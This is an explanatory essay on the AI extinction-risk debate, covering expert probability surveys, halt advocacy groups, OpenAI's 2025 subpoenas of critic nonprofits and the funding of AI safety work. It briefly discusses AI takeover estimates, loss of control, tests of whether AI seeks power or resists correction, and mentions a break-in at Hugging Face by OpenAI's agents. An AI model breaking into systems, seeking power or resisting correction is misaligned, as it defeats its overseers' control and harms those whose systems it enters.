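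In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a third group of experts, a panel of 272, gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The examples of catastrophe were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these are not estimates of the chance of extinction. A bad enough cyberattack could cause losses on that scale without threatening human survival.

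*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured "slowing or stopping" frontier development. That total combines people who would be happy with Amodei's pacing and people who agree with PauseAI, so it doesn't show how many want a halt.

### The famous scientists

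The field's best-known researchers disagree widely about the risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20%, Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of AI safety research, at 46%. LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is below 0.01%. Alexander notes that LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion. In September 2026, Hinton and Bengio joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could cause an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster rate. The group urged governments to act, Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*.

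Christiano has become more alarmed. Two days after Coxon's resignation, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In a November lecture, by then a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". He separately put the chance that misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or suffering from the collateral damage within a year at "maybe 20 percent". Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, merged the two estimates into a coin toss "over the next year or so", which makes Christiano sound more extreme than he was, though even the 20 percent estimate is startling from a board member.

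For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics tended to be more sceptical about explosive growth than people at the labs. This weakens Alexander's claim that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside. People at the labs may know more about what is coming, or they may have more reason to believe in their own products. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic, also suggests that academics became wary of speculation after the "AI winters", when earlier researchers' overpromising had given the field a bad name.

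It is therefore common for people who study AI to believe it might well cause extinction, but rare for them to be nearly certain. Halt advocates sometimes cite the surveys as though they supported Yudkowsky, but a researcher who answers 10% thinks humanity will probably be fine.

### Testing the forecasts

Years without a disaster count against some of these forecasts, but slowly. Suppose Christiano gave a 20% chance of disaster each year for five years and none occurred. If 20% had been right each time, the chance of five years without a disaster would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which is not surprising. After ten such years it would be about 11%, and people would have good reason to doubt the estimate. Williams took a bigger risk of being proved wrong by forecasting 70% in three years, although the forecast no longer applies if governments regulate AI or the labs slow down together.

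Yudkowsky's central claim, stated in the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is harder to test because nobody can observe what happens after superintelligence until somebody has built it. LeCun's estimate has a similar weakness, because decades without a catastrophe would be consistent with both a 0.01% risk and a danger that had yet to arrive. Researchers can test the reasoning behind the forecasts earlier, for instance by running experiments to see whether AI systems seek power or resist correction.

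The record of false alarms is also less damning than it looks. The worry about GPT-2 came from OpenAI itself, which feared misuse such as fake news, not extinction. The 2023 letter asked for time to prepare and didn't predict that the next model would kill anyone. Researchers had, if anything, underestimated the speed of progress. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date by which they saw an even chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047. Faster progress doesn't mean AI is deadly, but it weakens the claim that alarm about AI has always been premature.

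### What would make it a cult?

Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who studied thought reform in China, gave an influential account of cults in 1991. In his account, cults have a charismatic leader whom members come to worship, they use coercive persuasion, and those at the top exploit the members. A group of friends who share donors and read the same websites doesn't fit that description.

Yudkowsky is the nearest thing halt advocates have to such a leader, since his writing brought many of them to the subject. But people who take his arguments seriously contradict him in public and leave his organisation, MIRI. Hubinger once worked there and now works at Anthropic, whose research MIRI wants to halt, and his estimate of the risk for the next decade is far below Yudkowsky's figure. The Zizians, a handful of people who broke away from the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist community, where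 worry about AI is common, are much closer to a cult. Police and prosecutors have linked them to several killings. Their existence is a reason to watch for coercion in small, intense groups that expect the end of the world, but it is not evidence that PauseAI coerces anyone.

The charge that a social network amplifies the fear has better support. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2%. Worried people are more likely to attend such events, and someone who mostly meets other attendees could easily come to think that 50% is a normal estimate, just as members of a political party come to think their own views are normal.

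### Goertzel on Coxon

*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) gives the most developed version of the network argument. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, at first mostly accepted the popular story that Coxon quit because he became frightened of what he was building. He then decided that Coxon had already been afraid before he took the job.

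Goertzel's evidence comes from Coxon's biography. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 he won a "long-term future scholarship" of $20,159 from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. That figure comes from the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings, and Goertzel concedes that it is "online gossip at this point", because the detailed records no longer seem to be public. Coxon then took jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, had for years advised people to join the labs and change them from within.

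Goertzel argues that Coxon timed his resignation for maximum effect and that an organised network then spread the news. Coxon told TIME he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, and Goertzel takes this as proof that Coxon's agenda is advocacy. Still, Goertzel thinks Coxon's "doomerism seems heartfelt", admires his technical record and says that joining a lab to change it "isn't a stupid idea". But he objects that Coxon let people believe the work had changed his mind.

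If Goertzel has the order right, the resignation is weaker evidence of danger than it first appeared. A sceptic who became frightened while working at a lab would be an important witness, but someone who was already frightened when he joined might have left with the same warning whatever he saw there. This is the essay's best point, and Coxon's admirers should accept it.

The rest is less convincing. The scholarship suggests an early interest in EA's concerns, but a fellowship at a college with some EA funding is weak evidence of what Coxon believed. Goertzel himself says Coxon left two months before his equity vested, which would be odd for someone after money but not for a committed campaigner. In any case, Coxon's claim was about other people. He wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and that many executives choose milder words for the press, as Zeteo's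 *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows. Colleagues could confirm or deny that whatever his past, and Hubinger confirmed that he and others at Anthropic did believe AI could kill everyone.

The evidence of coordination comes mainly from Parker Thayer, a researcher who noticed that "AI doomers" had spread Coxon's posts within minutes. According to Ough, Musk replied that someone had long been preparing for "this psy op", though days later Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. People who already agree with a post tend to share it first, so the posts would have spread in much the same way without a plan. Messages arranging the publicity in advance would be better evidence.

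Even if Goertzel and Thayer are right about everything, they have described a political movement with a press strategy. Its members hold strong beliefs, seek jobs where they can be useful and try to get noticed. The same is true of environmental groups and trade unions, and none of it involves the control over members that Lifton described.

### Violence

The main groups calling for a halt reject violence by their members. PauseAI tells protesters to stay peaceful and obey the law. StopAI deliberately breaks the law, for example by blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices, but describes its methods as nonviolent. After its cofounder assaulted another member, the group said it had expelled him and warned the police.

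In a 2023 essay for TIME, Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on large AI training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He meant that states should enforce the ban by force if necessary, and he has said that individuals should not attack AI companies. A reader can reasonably find the proposal alarming, since an airstrike on another country's data centre could start a war, but it is about what governments should do and does not endorse individuals throwing firebombs.

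Public information about the man accused of attacking Altman's home links him more clearly to these groups' ideas than to any group's plans. His manifesto was about extinction, and he discussed AI on Discord. These groups run chat servers that strangers can join, so posting on one would show an interest in the subject, not that the group had directed him or knew what he intended.

If the manifesto is a true account of the suspect's reasons, the case shows that fear of extinction can help move a person to violence. One suspect is too few to estimate how often this happens among the millions of people who have read warnings of extinction. The case also doesn't settle whether groups like PauseAI make attacks more likely by spreading the fear or less likely by giving frightened people something lawful to do. To find out, researchers would need to compare many people with similar beliefs, including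 some who joined such groups and some who didn't. Meanwhile, campaigners can be careful, for instance by not describing individual researchers as murderers.

### What halt advocates ask for

Goertzel writes that MIRI and PauseAI think people should "just stop working on AI indefinitely". "Indefinitely" is accurate in that neither names an end date, but both have said what would have to change before development could resume. Their proposals would also leave much existing and specialised AI in use.

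The demands differ a good deal. The table includes the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025 and signed by Hinton and Bengio. It also includes the bill that Senator Sanders promised after Coxon's resignation. He and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill in September 2026, according to Common Dreams.

| Who | What would stop | When it could resume |
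|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general AI systems, under an international treaty | When developers can build them safely and under democratic control |
| MIRI | Training above a limit on computing power, and some research, under an international treaty | When it can proceed safely, which MIRI expects to take a long time |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of superintelligence | When there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support |
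| Sanders and Casar | AI development, with a complete ban on superintelligence | Once guardrails are in place, except for superintelligence |
| StopAI | Development of general-purpose AI | Never |

Only StopAI wants to end general-purpose AI permanently. The others set conditions for continuing development, but those conditions are vague. Somebody would have to decide how much scientific agreement was enough, in a field where views differ as widely as LeCun's and Yudkowsky's. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests asking American and Chinese experts which risks they see and how best to address them, as a step towards agreeing when development could continue, but predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority for now. People at an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, discussed a further condition, a deep understanding of how to align more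 advanced AI with what is good for humanity, but no existing test could show that anyone had reached it.

Opponents can fairly say that a pause with such conditions might last forever. Halt advocates reply that the conditions are vague because so little is known about controlling superintelligence, and that the companies building it should have to show that it is safe. Much of the disagreement is about who has the burden of proof, and calling someone a doomer doesn't help settle that.

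Some lab employees want governments to be able to slow AI development but aren't calling for a halt. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. The kind of treaty MIRI and PauseAI want would need some of the same tools, because each government would have to check that the others weren't secretly training a forbidden model.

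## What did OpenAI allege about who funds its critics?

In 2025 OpenAI sent legal demands for documents to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its plan to restructure. It said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk or another competitor was secretly paying them. Encode and others replied that they had no ties to Musk, and OpenAI hasn't shown that he paid any of the seven to campaign against it.

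Most people who make accusations about who funds AI critics can only hint, because they cannot force the critics to disclose their finances. OpenAI could try to force disclosure because it was in a lawsuit with Musk.

### How Musk's lawsuit reached outsiders

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left in 2018 and started xAI, a rival frontier lab, in 2023. OpenAI had meanwhile set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money from investors. In 2024 Musk sued, accusing the company of betraying its founding purpose.

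OpenAI wanted to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. Critics feared that the nonprofit would lose control of it and receive too small a share. In May 2025, OpenAI told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would keep control and become a significant shareholder (OpenAI, 2025), but this didn't satisfy everyone. Musk had asked the court to block the change until his case was over. Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March because he hadn't shown that he was likely to win, but she offered him an early trial.

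Musk had also offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets in February 2025. OpenAI later said he had asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to join the bid. Zuckerberg did not join, according to Malay Mail (2025). In April OpenAI (2025) countersued Musk. It called the offer a "fake takeover bid" meant to disrupt the company, and asked the court to stop him from attacking it further.

Before a trial in the United States, each side can gather evidence in a process called discovery. Either side can send a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, even to people who have nothing to do with the case. A lawyer can usually issue one without asking a judge first. If the recipient objects, the party that sent it has to ask a judge to enforce it.

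The counterclaims gave OpenAI a reason to ask outsiders about Musk. If he had secretly paid nonprofits to attack the company, the payments could have been part of the harassment it alleged. Even Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against the restructuring, accepted that the company could seek such evidence from third parties, but he said its requests had to be narrow and well founded. *OpenAI #15*, a compilation by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes Page's posts along with those of OpenAI's defenders and critics.

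### Which groups OpenAI subpoenaed

Hayden Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that seven groups had come forward by October 2025. OpenAI accused only one of them, Encode, of taking part in the lawsuit. Encode had announced in December 2024 that it was filing an amicus brief, in which an outsider advises the court, to support Musk's request to block the restructuring (Encode, 2024). Geoffrey Hinton backed Encode's effort. Encode said in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024) that it could represent the public's interest in the case.

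Filing such a brief does not make a group a party to the case. Delaware's attorney general also filed one, and Page joked that he expected OpenAI to subpoena her next.

| Group | What it had done | Part in the lawsuit | What OpenAI wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Opposed the restructuring and worked on SB 53, California's AI safety bill | Filed an amicus brief | Links to Musk and Meta, all funders, OpenAI's governance, SB 53 |
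| The Midas Project | Co-published The OpenAI Files, a critical report, and organised an open letter | None | Links to Musk and Meta, all funders, OpenAI's governance and investors |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Joined a campaign against the restructuring | None | All funders, OpenAI's governance, two other California bills |
| Ekō, an online campaigning group | Ran a petition to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission | None | All funders, OpenAI's governance |
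| San Francisco Foundation | Asked the state to protect the nonprofit's assets | None reported | Links to Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, OpenAI's governance |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Campaigned on the risks of advanced AI | None reported | A broad set of documents, much like Encode's |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) | Backed a bill that could have hindered the restructuring | None reported | Its funding and any links to Musk |

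Six of the seven critics wanted reform, either a better-governed OpenAI or stricter laws. The seventh, FLI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban. PauseAI and StopAI, which want far more from OpenAI than Encode does, aren't on the list. OpenAI was looking for opponents of its restructuring, largely regardless of how likely they thought human extinction was.

### What it asked for

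Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the nine requests the company had sent to Encode and said people could judge for themselves what they were about. Five concerned any role that Musk, his companies or people acting for him had in founding Encode, funding it or shaping what it said. Two of those five also covered Meta, Zuckerberg and FLI. A sixth concerned Musk's bid for OpenAI and any other attempt to buy it.

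The remaining three requests were much broader. OpenAI asked who had ever given Encode money, how much and when. It also asked for every document about OpenAI's own governance or structure. In request 7, it asked for all documents and communications about "SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", including any that showed Musk's involvement.

SB 53 makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The legislature was still debating it when the subpoena arrived in August. A literal answer to request 7 would have gone far beyond whether Musk had paid for any of the advocacy. It would have given OpenAI the private messages of people who were trying to regulate it, including any exchanges with lawmakers or former OpenAI employees.

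Field reported that OpenAI asked LASST for similar material about two other bills. SB 1047 was a stricter safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024, and AB 501 might have barred OpenAI's conversion.

The company also subpoenaed some people separately from their organisations. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in early August it served one subpoena on Encode and another on Nathan Calvin, the group's general counsel. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Two weeks later, a man from a firm called Smoking Gun Investigations knocked at the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, then The Midas Project's only employee. Max Tegmark, the president of FLI, also received a subpoena in August.

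### OpenAI's case

OpenAI had good reason to be suspicious of Musk. He ran a competitor, was suing OpenAI, and had tried to buy it with help from another competitor. If he also wanted to turn public opinion and state officials against OpenAI, paying a few respectable nonprofits would be a cheap way to do it. They would be more persuasive than Musk, and he could stay out of sight. OpenAI would have been careless not to ask whether this was happening.

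OpenAI had been making the accusation for months before the subpoenas became widely known. In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, it wrote that powerful detractors who stood to profit from its failure had "sponsored a false narrative". Musk's name appears nearly twenty times in the letter, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. On a call with nonprofits that opposed the restructuring, an OpenAI representative suggested that the groups were "funded by our competitors" and asked the competitors to "reveal themselves", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*.

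OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary accused the groups of continuing to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them", which she called the "more-than-million-dollar question". The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that she wanted to know whether their backers owned stakes in OpenAI's rivals. When a group asks a state to stop a company's restructuring, the public has good reason to want to know whether a rival with billions at stake is paying for the request.

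Kwon made his case on X on October 10, after Calvin had described the subpoenas there. He wrote that Encode had quickly filed in support of Musk without fully disclosing its funding, and that a safety organisation siding with Musk "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming it. He called subpoenas a routine step for any group that joins active litigation, and said a group with no relevant documents could simply say so.

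In a second post, Kwon explained why OpenAI had subpoenaed groups that had filed nothing in court. He said several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring, which raised questions about who funded them and whether they were coordinating. On the SB 53 request, he said lawyers normally ask for "all" documents at first and then negotiate over what the other side will hand over.

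Lawyers do tend to ask for more than they expect to get, and most of the requests to Encode were about Musk. But the requests they narrow in negotiation normally have some connection to the case, and Kwon did not explain why OpenAI needed messages about SB 53 that did not involve Musk.

### How the groups answered

Calvin wrote of Musk, "He doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him." He said he would have objected less if OpenAI had only asked Encode about its funders and its contacts with Musk. He objected to the deputy at his door and the demand for his private messages, which he took as an attempt to intimidate supporters of SB 53 while the bill was pending. He waited to speak out until Newsom had signed the bill because he didn't want the story to be about a fight between Encode and OpenAI.

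Kwon denied that SB 53 had anything to do with it, and said OpenAI had only offered comments on making the bill fit with other standards. In one of those comments, Goldman reports, OpenAI urged Newsom's office to treat a company as compliant if it had already signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from the bill's main requirements. Kwon was right that this was not outright opposition to the bill, but OpenAI clearly had an interest in its contents, which makes request 7 harder to dismiss as a lawyer's habit.

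Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have been happy to answer "man I wish". The company could also have looked up his group's tax return, which showed that it had brought in less than $75,000 the year before. Answering OpenAI's actual request in full, he said, would have meant handing over a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. The OpenAI Files drew partly on confidential conversations with people who had worked at the company, and disclosure could have seriously harmed some of them.

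Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, told Field that months before OpenAI subpoenaed the foundation, its staff had met the company's representatives and said they had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. Bell called the subpoena a "fishing expedition" to find out what the foundation was planning. She also thought the attention to subpoenas was distracting people from the restructuring.

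Page raised a similar objection on behalf of Encode, LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō. He wrote that all four had publicly criticised Musk, and that OpenAI had given no reason to connect them to him except that they disliked the restructuring. He also pointed out that Encode's court brief contained information about its funding. Groups can also have honest reasons for keeping their donors private. In 2021 the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their largest donors to the state, because it burdened people's freedom to associate.

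The subpoenas caused problems for the groups even when they refused to hand over documents. Encode's lawyers worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. When Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he said. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

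Some of the sharpest criticism came from current and former OpenAI insiders. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote on X that what Calvin described "doesn't seem great", and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight him over things that were already public. He warned his colleagues against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, a former board member, praised some of the company's safety research but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work".

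It's unclear whether OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. Timothy Lee, a journalist, said he had never heard of a company behaving like this in 20 years of covering such cases. He suggested that OpenAI might have hired lawyers who are as aggressive as possible for every client, and then failed to supervise them. OpenAI also subpoenaed Meta, which it could not have hoped to intimidate with legal bills. But Lee's explanation is less convincing because Kwon defended what the lawyers had done instead of apologising for it. A three-person nonprofit faces much the same legal bill whether the other side is malicious or careless.

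### What the courts decided

In August 2025 a judge who had let OpenAI gather evidence about Musk's bid said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" OpenAI was attempting. On August 29 a magistrate judge blocked further discovery into the bid and any role Meta had played in it, at least for the time being (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). This undercut the requests to Encode about the bid and Meta, but did not settle whether the nonprofits had to answer OpenAI's other requests. OpenAI carried on, and FLI received a subpoena on October 2.

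Encode had formally objected and produced no documents. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon said the two sides' lawyers had dealt with each other civilly, and that Encode's side had denied having some of the material and refused to respond about the rest. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," he wrote, adding that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered. Johnston had also avoided handing over everything the company wanted from him.

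OpenAI completed its restructuring later that October. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers sent the lawsuit to a jury in January 2026.

Three weeks before the trial, Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). This time he accused the billionaires themselves, Musk and Zuckerberg, of colluding against OpenAI. He also cited a New Yorker report that Musk had hired investigators to find damaging information about Sam Altman. In an interview about the letter, Chris Lehane alleged a coordinated effort by "two of the wealthiest, most powerful people in the world". California's attorney general was reviewing the letter, according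 to Russell's *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial*.

The case also revealed text messages in which, according to SFist (2026), Musk and Zuckerberg appeared to conspire against OpenAI, their shared competitor. OpenAI was therefore right that Musk sought allies against it and that Zuckerberg was one of the people he approached. But the texts are not evidence that Musk paid Encode or Ekō.

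On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. It also left open whether Musk had harassed the company, because the trial covered only three of his dozens of claims. OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending, according to Local News Matters. OpenAI had given those counterclaims as its reason for asking nonprofits about Musk, so it won the trial without having to prove that he had paid anyone.

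### Did Musk fund any of them?

Kwon's main evidence against Encode was that a safety group had taken Musk's side. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher at MIT, called this reasoning ridiculous because most people in AI safety were sceptical of OpenAI's restructuring. If a typical safety group would have opposed it without Musk's money, then opposing it is almost no evidence that he funded the group. Establishing whether he did requires looking at each group's accounts and history.

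The allegation about Encode looks false. Calvin's denial was specific and public, so OpenAI could easily embarrass him if a payment ever came to light. A Musk front group would also be unlikely to spend its time on SB 53, which would bind Musk's company xAI, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Musk had endorsed the stricter SB 1047 the year before.

The Midas Project's tax return makes the charge that Musk funds it implausible. Musk could offer $97.4 billion for OpenAI, so if he were funding its most persistent watchdog, he would presumably have given the group enough to hire a second person. The return covers only the year before the subpoena and wouldn't show a later gift, but Johnston denied having any money from Musk.

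There is less evidence about whether Musk funded the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō or LASST. The foundation denied any link to Musk before OpenAI subpoenaed it. The other two had criticised him in public, as one would expect of independent groups, though a careful front group might do the same. OpenAI produced nothing to suggest that he funded any of the three.

FLI is different, because Musk did fund it. He gave the institute $10 million for AI safety research in January 2015, eleven months before OpenAI was founded, and he signed its 2023 letter calling for a pause. OpenAI was entitled to wonder about that relationship. But the 2015 gift can't have been payment for attacking a company that didn't exist yet, and FLI was worried about advanced AI before Musk had a competing lab to protect. To support the charge, OpenAI would need to find more recent funding or some sign that Musk had influenced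 what the institute said about the restructuring.

OpenAI had the most reason to be suspicious of CANI, which was so new that no tax filing yet showed its donors and which was backing a bill aimed at the same restructuring that Musk was fighting in court. In July 2025 OpenAI filed a complaint with California's Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's lobbying rules. It accused CANI of breaking those rules and of having hidden ties to Musk, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025). OpenAI also thought the group might have invented its leaders' identities, according to ChainCatcher.

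One of those leaders, Jeffrey Gardner, whom OpenAI had called a "prop", turned out to be a real person who prepared students for the law school admission test. OpenAI also suspected a link to Musk because Gardner lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple behind the company told the San Francisco Standard that their street used to be called Tesla Street, and that Musk knew nothing about it.

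That clue was worthless, but that doesn't show who paid for CANI. The group denied any ties to Musk, but its donors are anonymous, so the denial is hard to check. CANI could have let an independent auditor see its donor list without publishing the names. O'Leary's question was fair to ask of CANI, but much less fair to ask of a watchdog whose tax return was already public.

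## Who pays for AI safety advocacy, and who pays for the campaign against it?

OpenAI looked for evidence that Musk was funding its critics, but Anthropic, another rival, has much better documented links to AI safety groups. Two of Anthropic's early investors are among the field's largest donors, and the company and its staff have given millions to a political network that campaigns for AI regulation. On the other side, the largest super PAC network opposing strict regulation got more than 90% of its disclosed money from Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, and from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Another group on that side, run by a former Trump aide, keeps its donors secret.

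### Donors with stakes in Anthropic

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the biggest donor to AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to the field in 2025 and expected to give about $1 billion in 2026. Much of this pays for research. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, is funded by a $36 million grant.

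Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, has funded AI safety for longer than most donors. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*, a machine-compiled page best treated as a rough guide, puts his lifetime giving to the field at more than $150 million. Most of it goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributed about $34 million in 2025.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz also invested in it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei and later joined Anthropic. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) describes Coefficient Giving as having close ties to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic.

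The funding charge is strongest here, because the payments are real and the donors had a financial interest in a frontier lab. Redwood Research, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) have all received money from at least one of these donors. AI safety groups do get some of their money from Anthropic investors, and the groups' supporters shouldn't dismiss the charge.

It is less clear that the donors' investments in Anthropic explain their giving. Tallinn helped found FLI in 2014, and Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $7.7 million to MIRI in 2020, all before Anthropic existed. These donors probably invested in Anthropic because they were already worried about AI.

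Future grants may depend on Anthropic's success, which is a subtler problem. In September 2026 Stan wrote that the next wave of this money, which the article put at $40 billion a year, depended on two AI companies listing their shares. Anthropic went public that November. A safety group that hopes for some of the money now has a reason to want the shares to do well, even if no donor mentions them. Such a group might naturally criticize Anthropic less, which is a different bias from exaggerating the danger of AI. Researchers could look for such leniency by comparing how the same groups respond when Anthropic and OpenAI do similar things.

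### Which halt advocates receive lab-linked money?

The Future of Life Institute accepts no donations from Anthropic, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any other AI company, according to its *Finances* page.

The Future of Life Institute's audited *Financial Statements* also make large secret gifts unlikely in 2025, the year OpenAI subpoenaed it. FLI received $45,234,659 in contributions that year, of which $45,197,838 came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related body whose board includes FLI's executive director. All other donors together gave less than $37,000. Musk could in principle have given to Lightcone, whose own donors do not appear in the accounts. A likelier source is Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who is by far FLI's largest donor and made a huge gift in 2021. FLI set part of that gift aside as an endowment and still draws on endowment funds. It spent $46.2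 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities and $5.8 million on marketing and communications.

FLI has one connection to a lab through Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor who has donated to FLI and has sat on its board since its founding. FLI says he is one of five directors and follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the rest. A critic can still fairly point out that FLI refuses Anthropic's money but has an Anthropic investor helping to run it. But the ban on superintelligence that FLI has called for would hardly help Anthropic's shareholders.

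MIRI has taken money from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, so it too has donors linked to AI labs, although the treaty it wants would stop much of Anthropic's work. Anthropic's announcements and the super PACs' filings show no payments to PauseAI, ControlAI or StopAI. That is weak evidence about their funding, since groups like these generally don't have to publish their donors' names.

### Anthropic's political giving

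Anthropic gave Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The group is a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that can campaign on political issues without naming its donors. Anthropic (2026) stated that the group cannot use either donation to influence the election of any candidate.

Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had disclosed that restriction. Several news organisations, including Transformer, had assumed that the money would pay for super PACs. The mistake probably helped Public First, because Anthropic's apparent backing made the group look like a serious opponent.

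The restriction also matters less than it sounds. If Public First Action was going to spend $20 million on public education anyway, Anthropic's gift frees $20 million from other donors for elections. By June 30 the group had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and only a quarter of that had come from Anthropic.

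Anthropic's employees face no such restriction on their own donations. Dario Amodei gave $1 million in May 2026 to the super PAC Public First, which can spend it for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Five colleagues gave about $2.2 million more. In April, the company had set up AnthroPAC, which gives directly to candidates and can accept at most $5,000 a year from each employee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

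Citation Needed's *Public First*, a compilation of federal election filings, describes the network's super PACs as "funded chiefly by" Anthropic, but its own figures don't support this. The super PACs had raised $12.9 million, of which Anthropic's people had given about $3.2 million, roughly a quarter. The compilation also lists $23.3 million in spending by the super PACs, so at least $10 million must have come from outside the $12.9 million.

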